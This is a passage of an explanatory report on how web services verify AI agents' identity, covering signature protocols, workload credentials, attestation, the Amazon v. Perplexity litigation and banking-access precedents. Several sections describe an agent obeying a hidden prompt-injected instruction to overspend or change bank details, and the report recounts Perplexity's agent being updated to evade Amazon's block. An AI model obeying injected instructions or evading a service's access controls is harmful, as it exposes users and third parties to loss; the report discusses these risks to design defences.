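2. For each request, the agent signs a chosen set of parts with the private key. The set must include the service's domain or the full address of the page, as well as the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The agent adds three headers to the request. They contain the directory's address, the list of signed parts and the signature.
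4. The service fetches the public key from the directory and stores a copy for later requests.
5. The service uses the key to check that the signature matches the request and has not expired. It can then log, limit, allow or block requests from that directory's address.

A simplified request from Ana's agent to her accounting service might look like this, with long values shortened:

```
POST /suppliers/17
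Host: accounting.example
Cookie: session=ana-7f3c...
Content-Digest: sha-256=:X48E...:
Signature-Agent: sig="ledgerco.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796472000; expires=1796472060;
    keyid="NFcW..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:jdq0...:
```

"Signature-Input" lists the signed parts: the method (POST), the service's domain, the path, a hash of the request's body and the directory's address. The signature expires after 60 seconds.

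The cookie identifies Ana's account and the signature identifies LedgerCo, so the service can identify both a user and an agent, much as it could with a delegation token. But nothing in the request shows that Ana connected the agent to her account. A thief could have copied her cookie and given it to an agent that LedgerCo runs for the thief.

### Replayed requests and stolen keys

Until it expires, a signature that covers only the service's domain works for any request to that domain. Suppose Ana's agent signs a request to read an invoice this way, and someone finds the request in a log file. That person could attach the signature to a request to change a supplier's bank details. If the signature also covered the method, path and body, they could only repeat the original request. Meunier and Major recommend signing the method and path but don't require it.

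An expiry time limits how long a copied signature is useful. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check whether a request reuses a nonce, a number meant to be used only once. A service that tracks nonces can refuse a repeated request even before its signature expires.

A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign new requests. The company can remove the key from its directory, but each service keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its stored copy of the directory. The sample directory in the draft lets services keep a copy for a day. The protocol has no way to notify them of the removal sooner.

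The company can also replace a key without losing its reputation, because services recognise the directory's address rather than the key. A baseline for LedgerCo's agents would therefore remain valid after its keys change.

This makes it important that nobody can claim another company's address. At a working group meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF (2025)). A related attack works against a service that stores keys without recording where it found them. An attacker publishes a key at their own address, waits for the service to store it, then uses the key to sign a request that gives LedgerCo's address. The service finds the key in its store and attributes the request to LedgerCo without checking LedgerCo's directory. The current draft prevents this by requiring services to look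 up the address and key as a pair.

### Which agents sign and which services check

As of autumn 2026, several large companies sign at least some of their agents' requests:

| Agent | Signing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | signs its outgoing requests |
| Google-Agent | signs some requests, as an experiment |
| Meta's Muse | began signing some requests around October 12, 2026 |
| Browsers on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | sign with a key belonging to Amazon's service |

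According to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), few of Muse's requests carried a signature by the end of October. Amazon's AgentCore hosts agents for other companies, so a signature with Amazon's key identifies the host, not the company that built the agent or the user it acts for. Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, but counts an agent as verified only after its operator registers a key directory. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have also added support for the protocol. Google advises sites to keep checking its agents' network addresses by default and to use signatures as additional evidence.

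A site can recognize an agent, decide to allow it, and still block it. *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google listed six ways this happens to its own agent. The causes include shared IP addresses and CAPTCHAs inside pages. A site may run several checks, and those that don't use the agent's signature still treat it as an unknown visitor.

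Companies deployed the protocol well before the IETF working group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026. Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots in July 2025. Meunier and Major intend the protocol to become a standard, but it is still a draft, and this version expires on March 5, 2027.

### Workload identities inside a company

A company can use stronger checks on its own agents, because it controls the machines they run on. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives each workload (a running piece of software) an identifier within a trust domain, such as one company's systems. Kasselman and colleagues describe how a workload obtains its credential:

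1. When the workload starts, a provisioning system gathers evidence about it, such as which platform started it and where it is running.
2. The system compares the evidence with the company's policy.
3. If the evidence passes, the system issues a credential that soon expires.
4. The system renews the credential automatically, and can check the workload again each time.

Suppose Ana's employer runs an agent that reads the customer database. When the agent connects, it and the database can each present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key. Engineers call this mutual TLS, or mTLS. The exchange shows the database that the process at the other end passed the company's checks when it received its credential. It doesn't show whether Ana asked for the data, or what the process will do next. On the second point, Otsuka and colleagues say that SPIFFE authenticates the container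 and not its content.

The strength of the proof also depends on the credential's format. SPIFFE offers a token that works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use a copied token until it expires. A certificate is useless without its private key, and a company can keep that key in hardware that makes copying difficult.

Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards, regulations and guidance documents relevant to agents, and rated only SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work as ready for production. Both covered only identity, not permissions. WIMSE's own credential format was in its final round of group comments in July 2026, according to notes from that month's IETF meeting. The goal was to finish it by November.

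Brian Campbell suggested at the November 2025 meeting that mTLS would also be a cheaper solution for web bots. It works less well on the open web because many sites sit behind a proxy such as Cloudflare's. The agent's secure connection ends at the proxy, which opens a new one to the site, so the site cannot check the agent's certificate itself. A Web Bot Auth signature is part of the request, so it can pass through if the proxy leaves the signed parts unchanged.

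### Attestation of the software being run

Before SPIFFE issues a credential, its checks can include attestation, which is machine-produced evidence of what software is running. An outside service can ask for such evidence too. Under Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal, the agent's login token carries the evidence or a reference to it. The service checks the evidence's signature, compares its measurements of the software with known-good values, and confirms that it is recent and matches the service's own nonce.

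A valid attestation result shows that a particular machine reported running approved software at that time. A company's signature cannot show this, because LedgerCo could sign requests from any software. Attestation could also support the claim about which model an agent uses, which the service otherwise has to take on trust.

However, the service needs an up-to-date list of approved measurements. If LedgerCo updates an honest agent before the list changes, the agent will fail the check. The evidence may also cover only part of the agent. If LedgerCo's program sends its questions to a model at another company, measurements of LedgerCo's machine don't show which model answered. The evidence can also reveal details of LedgerCo's systems that LedgerCo would rather keep private.

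Another problem is that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run many copies at once, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. Proving that a request came from one particular copy requires a key tied to hardware.

### Card networks' schemes for shopping agents

Shops have a stronger reason than most websites to ask who sent an agent, because someone has to bear the loss if a purchase is fraudulent. Rijo reports that in October 2025 Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built two schemes, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard and Rabobank, a Dutch bank, have since completed the first card payment initiated by an agent in the Netherlands.

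Meunier and Major's protocol, which the payment schemes build on, lets a shop check that the holder of a recognised agent key signed the request. The protocol leaves out authorization and delegation, so it cannot show that the cardholder agreed to the purchase. The payment schemes have to supply that evidence separately.

If Ana sets a €200 limit for a printer and a malicious web page causes her agent to order one for €900, the shop or card network can catch the mistake only if it has a record of her limit or asks her.

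### What a valid proof leaves open

The table compares the three kinds of technical proof in five situations. It assumes that the attestation measures the agent's code and uses a key that cannot leave the machine.

| Situation | Company's signature | Workload credential | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent does its task | valid | valid | valid |
| Ana's agent obeys a hidden instruction | valid | valid | valid |
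| A thief logs in to Ana's account through the same company's agent | valid | valid | valid |
| An attacker changes the agent's code | valid | valid until renewal, if the company checks the code | fails |
| An attacker copies the agent's key | valid until services drop the key | valid until it expires | fails |

None of the three proofs detects a hidden instruction, because the right software is still running with the right key. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) therefore advises services to make two further checks before any consequential action. The service should confirm that the user's permission covers this exact action and is still in force. It should then apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the user, which remain in place even if the agent is hijacked.

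The proofs also don't catch the thief in the table, who needs only Ana's password and an ordinary account with the agent's company. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", which end users direct but whose requests are signed by the infrastructure or browsing platform. Every customer's agent can therefore arrive with the same signature. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents this as a general problem, in which servers can observe an intermediary but no longer the user.

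*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one remedy, a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act on one account behind a shared agent. If the identifier stays the same between visits, the accounting service could treat an unfamiliar one on Ana's account like an unfamiliar device and ask her about it. The service would not need to know her name at LedgerCo. But if LedgerCo sent the same identifier to every site, the sites could combine what they know about her.

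Two valid signatures on one request don't prove that one signer authorized the other. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice's agent, which uses a remote browser run by another company. The agent signs its request, and the browser signs the request it forwards, including the agent's signature. The service can tell that both took part, but not that Alice's agent allowed the browser to act for it.

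### Using a verified identity in a risk score

Anti-abuse systems look for automation because abusers rely on it. Slides about reCAPTCHA from a 2025 IETF meeting describe agents as "guilty by association" for this reason. When a service scores risk, it can treat a verified identity as some evidence in an agent's favour.

The obvious method is to add the signature to the formula as one more feature, but this works poorly on a mixed history. In the earlier mixed history, with 100 logins by Ana and 100 by her cloud agent, a cloud login scored 0.04. Suppose the agent signs all of its logins, and across the whole service 1% of logins carry LedgerCo's signature and the rest are unsigned. The new scores are:

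- signed login from the cloud: 0.04 × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.0008
- unsigned login from the cloud: 0.04 × (0.99 / 0.5) = 0.08

A thief who rents a machine from the same cloud provider and doesn't sign the login now gets a suspicion score 100 times the agent's, but still far below the threshold of 1. The formula treats features as independent, so the score doesn't reflect that this account has never had an unsigned cloud login.

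The signature works better as a way to choose which history to compare the login with. The service then scores the thief's unsigned login against Ana's own history and requires a check, as it does when the agent has a separate credential.

This method works only if the agent signs its logins consistently. If three of its cloud logins arrive unsigned and Ana confirms them, they enter her history, which is enough to let the thief pass.

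Operators could also declare their agents' normal behaviour. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which an operator states its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. A service could use the declared rate as a baseline for an agent that has no history yet. A dishonest operator could declare a high rate, so the service would still need its own limit.

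A service must also decide how to score a signature it cannot check. If LedgerCo's key directory goes offline, services whose stored copies expire can no longer verify any of LedgerCo's agents. Meunier and Major advise keeping "unverified" separate from "invalid" and treating an unverified signature as one signal among several. A service that blocked every unverified request would lock out all of LedgerCo's customers during the outage.

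### What a missing signature shows

Signing is voluntary, so most agents' requests may arrive without a signature. Suppose agents make 10% of visits to a site, one agent visit in five is signed, and people never sign. Before checking for a signature, the site would give any visit a 10% chance of being an agent's. If the visit is unsigned, the chance falls only to about 8%:

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.90) = 0.082

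If 99% of agent visits were signed, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Meunier and Major take a stricter view and write that a service learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature.

The unsigned agents are also unlikely to be a random sample. Wang and colleagues point out that malicious operators can avoid identifying themselves, and that honest ones may not identify themselves consistently. Loosemore contrasts the cloud agents that sign with others that work inside the customer's own browser or app.

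A missing signature can be a warning sign within a single account's history. If Ana's cloud agent has signed every request for six months, an unsigned request from the same cloud departs from the agent's baseline. A thief who knows this can avoid the comparison by copying Ana's session cookie and imitating her home browser, because Ana's own requests have never been signed.

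## Whether agents should have to identify themselves

A company that wants its agents to pass for ordinary customers can leave their requests unsigned, because no general rule requires a signature. The case for changing that has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A service cannot manage risk or assign responsibility unless it knows that an agent is acting.
2. It cannot reliably find this out from the outside.
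3. Agents can carry identities that a service can verify.
4. Therefore agents should have to carry them.

These premises are not enough to show that agents should have to identify themselves. Anyone defending this requirement must also show that too few agents would identify themselves voluntarily, and that the requirement's benefits outweigh its burdens on users.

What an agent would have to reveal also matters. The first premise directly supports only a requirement to disclose that an agent is acting, while the strongest privacy objections are to revealing the person it acts for.

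### Who wants identification, and how much of it

In the OpenID Foundation's report, South advises the people who build and run agent systems to replace impersonation with delegation, in which agents remain "identifiable as distinct from the user they represent". This recommendation is not a call for a law. South also thinks that the open web needs reliable authentication of agents to protect it from "lockdown", because sites that can't tell welcome agents from unwelcome ones might block both.

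South and colleagues want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action. The agent's credential would be tied to the person's digital identity, which might be only an email account. One aim is to protect online spaces meant for people. A forum could admit agents that act for a verified person instead of banning all software.

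In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers for individual instances, such as one chat session, so that an investigator would know whom to contact about a malfunction. They thought identifiers were most warranted for systems that can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people. They focused on incentives for adoption. Alan Chan also co-wrote the paper by South and colleagues, so the two proposals are not independent support for the idea.

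None of these proposals would legally require every agent to identify itself to every website. Amazon comes closer, saying that outside shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A shop could therefore refuse even an agent that operates openly.

### Whether a service needs to know that an agent is acting

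People already use software to act on websites without announcing it. Ana may dictate an address or let her browser fill in her card number, and the shop treats the result as hers. On this view, an agent is another such tool, and she need not disclose that she uses it. Flanagan mentions people who might use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. Requiring them to announce their agents everywhere would in effect make some of them disclose a disability.

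The best reply is that a stranger can use prompt injection to redirect an agent, but not a program that fills in card numbers. If a stranger gets Ana's agent to change a supplier's bank details, the supplier may lose money without having agreed to the risk. That is a reason for agents to identify themselves before making a payment or changing bank details. A site has much less reason to know that an agent is reading its opening hours.

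The tool argument also has a drawback for users. If everything the agent does counts as Ana's own act, then she bought the €900 printer that it ordered against her instructions. Someone who wants access controls to treat the agent as a tool may still want it to count as a separate party when they dispute such a purchase.

Another objection is that the service can get the assurance it needs without an identity. It rests on Flanagan's point that an agent can prove its authority without revealing who granted it. If an accounting service receives a valid permission to read one invoice, it may not matter whether a person, a script or an agent presents it.

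Proof of authority is enough for a single decision, but a service has other purposes that require more. To detect that one product has changed bank details in 400 accounts, the service needs a label that those requests share. To keep a baseline, it needs a label that stays the same between visits. A pseudonym can meet both needs if someone can contact the operator when the agent misbehaves. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that for some purposes a service needs a stable label and a responsible party, but seldom the user's name.

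### Whether anyone could enforce the duty

One objection to requiring agents to identify themselves is that criminals will not sign their agents' requests, or will sign them with stolen keys. The objection is stronger when a service cannot reliably detect agents, because it then has no reliable way to find the ones that break the rule.

Suppose a site receives 90,000 visits from people and 10,000 from agents. Its detector catches 95% of unsigned agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. The table compares a voluntary scheme, in which a fifth of agent visits are signed, with a mandatory one that almost everyone obeys.

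| Agent visits signed | Unsigned agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,600 | 900 | 89% |
| 99% | 95 | 900 | 10% |

Requiring agents to identify themselves reduces the number of unlabelled agents by almost 99%, but the site still flags the same 900 people. Nine out of ten enforcement decisions would now affect a person. If the site blocked everyone it flagged, it would block some people who use screen readers and dictation software.

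Defenders of an identification rule can answer that a regulator could set up a test site, send each major company's agent to it, and check whether the requests carry valid signatures, instead of trying to catch agents one visit at a time. A few companies run many of the agents that ordinary people use, so this could bring most agent traffic from honest users into compliance.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would do little to directly stop a thief with a self-hosted agent. But if honest agents signed consistently, a missing signature would become a useful warning sign on more accounts, which is a better reason for the requirement than hoping attackers will comply.

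### Who would control the identities

The third premise is true as a matter of engineering, but someone has to decide which identities to accept. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, but Cloudflare verifies only agents whose operators register. A large company can do this easily, but a student who runs an open-source agent at home might have to apply to every major network separately. Under a compulsory scheme, a refusal could shut the agent out of much of the web.

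Some possible gatekeepers also have interests of their own. Google makes an agent, a browser and a widely used CAPTCHA. Amazon runs a shop that blocks agents and a cloud service that hosts them. Neither fact proves misconduct, but a rule that gave such companies control over access would need published criteria and a right of appeal.

Open registration has the opposite weakness, because an identity that anyone can obtain in a second shows very little except that the same party has returned. South describes an early approach in the Model Context Protocol that let any client register with a server and receive credentials. This made connecting easy but produced large numbers of anonymous clients.

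South also warns against letting each vendor invent its own scheme, because developers would have to repeat the integration work and each scheme would bring its own vulnerabilities. A shared format with several issuers would help. The web's security certificates work that way, although browser makers still decide which of the competing issuers to trust. In 2024, for example, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer, after a series of compliance failures.

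### Why honest agents may prefer to stay silent

Services can use an agent's signature to block it as easily as to admit it. Suppose 30 of 100 shops refuse any agent that identifies itself, while only 10 detect and block an unsigned one. A signed agent then gets into 70 shops and an unsigned one gets into 90. A rule requiring signatures would need penalties large enough to outweigh the loss of those 20 shops, or limits on when a shop may refuse an agent.

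Shops have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Flanagan describes an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade. Constantin reports that Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity accuses Amazon of protecting "the pervasive advertising" it shows customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

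A shop can reply that it has never had to deal with every intermediary. Amazon compares agents with food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weaker when the customer already has an account and the agent places an order the customer could have placed by hand. An agent that identifies itself is also not always worse off. Flanagan notes that a service that knows it is dealing with an agent could offer it more efficient ways to exchange information and complete a transaction.

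### What an identifier reveals about its user

Flanagan mainly worries that services could link one person's activities in different parts of life. An agent might help a user look for affordable housing, manage an illness and find a new contract without their current client knowing. An agent can identify itself as an agent without identifying its user, but the details that services exchange to trust it could reveal who the user is.

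Using a separate identifier for each service reduces the danger. South and colleagues similarly suggest giving one person's work assistant and personal assistant different credentials, so that a service can reject actions that cross from one setting into the other. This protection also makes a harmful agent harder to trace, which conflicts with the first premise.

A label can reveal private information about a user even without a user number. If a company made an agent only for people undergoing cancer treatment, a signature naming the product would reveal something about every customer's health. Naming a large general-purpose assistant reveals far less. A rule requiring every agent to name its product would therefore reduce privacy most for users of small, specialized agents.

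### A duty at work and a duty on the open web

Most of these objections are weaker inside a company. An employer owns the customer database and decides which software may use it. An employee has no general right to bring in an outside agent, and the employer can keep its own register without giving power to an outside gatekeeper. The employer can also enforce the duty to identify by issuing agent credentials only to registered agents and forbidding agents to use employees' sessions, so it doesn't have to detect agents by their behaviour.

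The case for compulsory identification is strong for agents with access to an employer's important systems, because the employer carries much of the risk and clearly needs to know who exported a customer list at 2 a.m. This holds even though detailed agent records can be used to watch staff, whose privacy still matters at work, and old software and shared keys make the change expensive.

On the open web, the service and the user may want different things, and neither has authority over the other. A shop that decides how agents must identify themselves also chooses how its customers may compare its prices. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity centers on this conflict between service and user.

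### Amazon v. Perplexity: the claims

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that shops in the user's signed-in Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity that agents must act transparently in its store and that Comet's agent had no permission to be there. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version of Comet within 24 hours that evaded the barrier.

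Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and on a similar California law. Perplexity answered that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers.

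Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held in that case that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even though users had willingly shared their credentials. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied that approach to AI agents.

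### What the courts decided

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | District court, San Francisco | barred Comet's assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued |
| March 17, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | put that order on hold during the appeal |
| August 4, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | cancelled the order and returned the case to the district court |
| September 10, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | rejected Amazon's further attempt to keep Comet out |

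The district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's agent had accessed Amazon's systems unlawfully. The appeals judges focused on who had accessed them. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. That analogy would have strengthened Amazon's case.

The panel eventually decided that the user had entered Amazon's servers, not Perplexity or its assistant. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the panel reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person who intentionally enters a computer system or part of one, and that the assistant cannot be that person because it is a tool. Perplexity received screenshots and returned instructions, which the panel found did not by itself amount to entering the servers. The California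 claim failed for the same reason.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users of agents criminally liable, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026).

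Groups with a wider interest in the result supported both sides. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting Amazon. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are best placed to guard against the unintended actions of powerful agents.

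### Where the dispute stands

The August decision was narrow. The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It ruled on the meaning of "access" in two laws and on the facts before it, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. The panel added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

Amazon then turned to contract law, and on September 20 it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, telling users that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had accepted. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. By late September, the Perplexity case was back in the district court, with no order barring Comet and no final ruling on Perplexity's liability.

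The accusation could matter because the August decision depended on how Comet works. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's servers, the decision's reasoning would no longer fit the facts. The reasoning may also not fit an agent in a cloud browser, where a machine rented by the agent's developer opens the shop's pages. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine exactly what each provider does, without a clear rule for when the provider becomes the legally relevant actor.

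### What the case tests

The ruling supports the tool argument, but only on the question of who enters a computer. The court did not decide that an agent may conceal itself. If Amazon can set terms for its users, it can presumably require them to use only agents that identify themselves, though it might have to block or sue its own customers to enforce such terms. Goldman sees a problem with contract barriers, which could expose people to liability at every site whose terms they haven't checked, but also with disregarding them, since Amazon had made its wishes clear and could ask why the law should ignore them.

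Amazon's block on Meta's Muse is evidence for the incentive objection. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. But Amazon had also asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, so Muse would probably still have been blocked if it had identified itself. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, even though OpenAI's already signs its requests. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship.

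Muse began signing some requests about three weeks later. Nothing published shows that the block prompted the change, or that Amazon rewarded it.

### Banking apps that used customers' passwords

Banks faced a similar problem long before AI agents. Budgeting and payment apps asked customers for their online-banking passwords, logged in as them and read the pages, a practice known as screen scraping. Banks saw valid passwords arriving from data centres. They warned about theft and confusion over liability, while the app companies replied that customers had asked for the service and that banks wanted to suppress competition.

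In 2016, Germany's competition authority found that banking-industry terms violated competition law by restricting customers' use of their PINs and transaction codes with outside payment services. In the United States, a 2019 security change at the bank PNC stopped many customers from connecting to the payment app Venmo. PNC pointed customers to Zelle, a rival service it partly owned.

### The European bargain

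The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, brought these firms under regulation. A firm that wants to read customers' payment accounts or start payments from them has to register with a national authority or obtain its authorization. Technical rules that took effect in September 2019 require the firm to identify itself to the bank with a qualified certificate issued by a supervised company. The certificate contains the firm's registration number, its permitted role and the name of its regulator.

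A connection works roughly as follows:

1. The firm connects to the bank and presents its certificate.
2. The bank checks the certificate and the firm's permitted role.
3. The customer proves their identity to the bank, usually with two factors.
4. The bank gives the firm the data or carries out the payment that the customer approved.

The firm identifies itself with a certificate and gets its authority from the customer's approval. When the customer isn't actively asking for the data, the rules normally let the firm fetch it no more than four times in 24 hours. A bank can apply that limit because it can distinguish the firm's requests from the customer's.

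The rules that required firms to identify themselves also gave them a right of access. A bank cannot require a firm to sign a contract with it first, and it may refuse access only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorized or fraudulent use. It must report any such refusal to its regulator. If an unauthorized payment goes through a payment firm, the bank refunds the customer first and can recover the money from the firm if the firm was responsible. Such firms must carry insurance or a similar guarantee.

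A payment firm that identifies itself gains legal protection against a bank that would rather not deal with it, which answers the incentive objection more directly than any signature can. The protection has been imperfect, because a bank can give a competitor access and still make that access inconvenient. In 2020 the European Banking Authority had to explain which hurdles in banks' interfaces were unlawful obstacles, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed a replacement law with a list of prohibited ones.

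The certificates also illustrated the registry problem. When the United Kingdom's transition out of the EU ended in December 2020, British firms lost the right to use these EU certificates. The UK regulator changed its rules so that they could use another kind and keep serving British customers. The authority behind the firms' identities had changed, although their software was no less trustworthy than before.

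### Section 1033 in the United States

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to obtain their financial data electronically, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau finished its main rule only in October 2024. The rule would have required banks to provide a free interface for firms that customers authorized, and would have barred banks from letting those firms access it with customers' passwords. A bank could have turned away a firm that did not provide its legal name, website, contact details and a standard company identifier.

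Two banking groups and a Kentucky bank sued on the day the bureau announced the rule. In May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, asked the court to strike down its own rule, then decided in July to rewrite it. In October 2025 the court barred enforcement while the bureau reconsidered, before any bank had to comply.

Part of the argument resembled the one about Comet. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. The banks disputed that this definition covers a commercial app that a customer has chosen. When the bureau reopened the rule in August 2025, it asked who should count as a representative and whether banks could charge for access.

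In the meantime, many large US banks had replaced password sharing with tokens under contracts with data companies such as Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase said it would charge for such access, and that September it announced an agreement with Plaid that included fees.

Many apps therefore identified themselves without being forced to. The law had more effect on the terms of access. European firms received a right of access along with the duty to identify themselves, while American firms had to negotiate with the banks that controlled the accounts. The two markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. But it suggests that a duty on agents alone would strengthen whichever company controls the account, and that a matching duty on services to grant access would change the terms.

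### Where the comparison with banking fails

Access to bank accounts is a narrower problem than agents' access to websites in general. The European rules cover a few kinds of access, mainly reading account data and starting payments, so a regulator can define what each firm may do. But an agent on the web might read a page, write a complaint and cancel a subscription. A right of access covering all of these would be difficult to write, and a small website could not afford the interface that a bank has to maintain.

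A customer's claim to their own bank records is also stronger than a shopper's claim to use any software in any shop. Shops can normally choose whom they do business with, and a right of access for agents would limit that freedom. The case for such a right is stronger where a company holds a person's own data or dominates a market than where the person can easily go elsewhere.

The number of parties differs too. Europe licensed a few hundred non-bank firms, each with a legal address, insurance and a regulator. But Ana can download an open-source agent and run it on her own computer in an evening. A law requiring a licensed operator would exclude her or force her to use a large company's product. If the law let her vouch for herself, her agent could sign its requests, but the signature would give a bank little of the assurance it gets from a regulated firm.

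A banking certificate identifies a firm whose software usually performs a fixed function. It was not designed to show that the software has interpreted a customer's instructions correctly, and correct interpretation is much less certain when the software is an agent.
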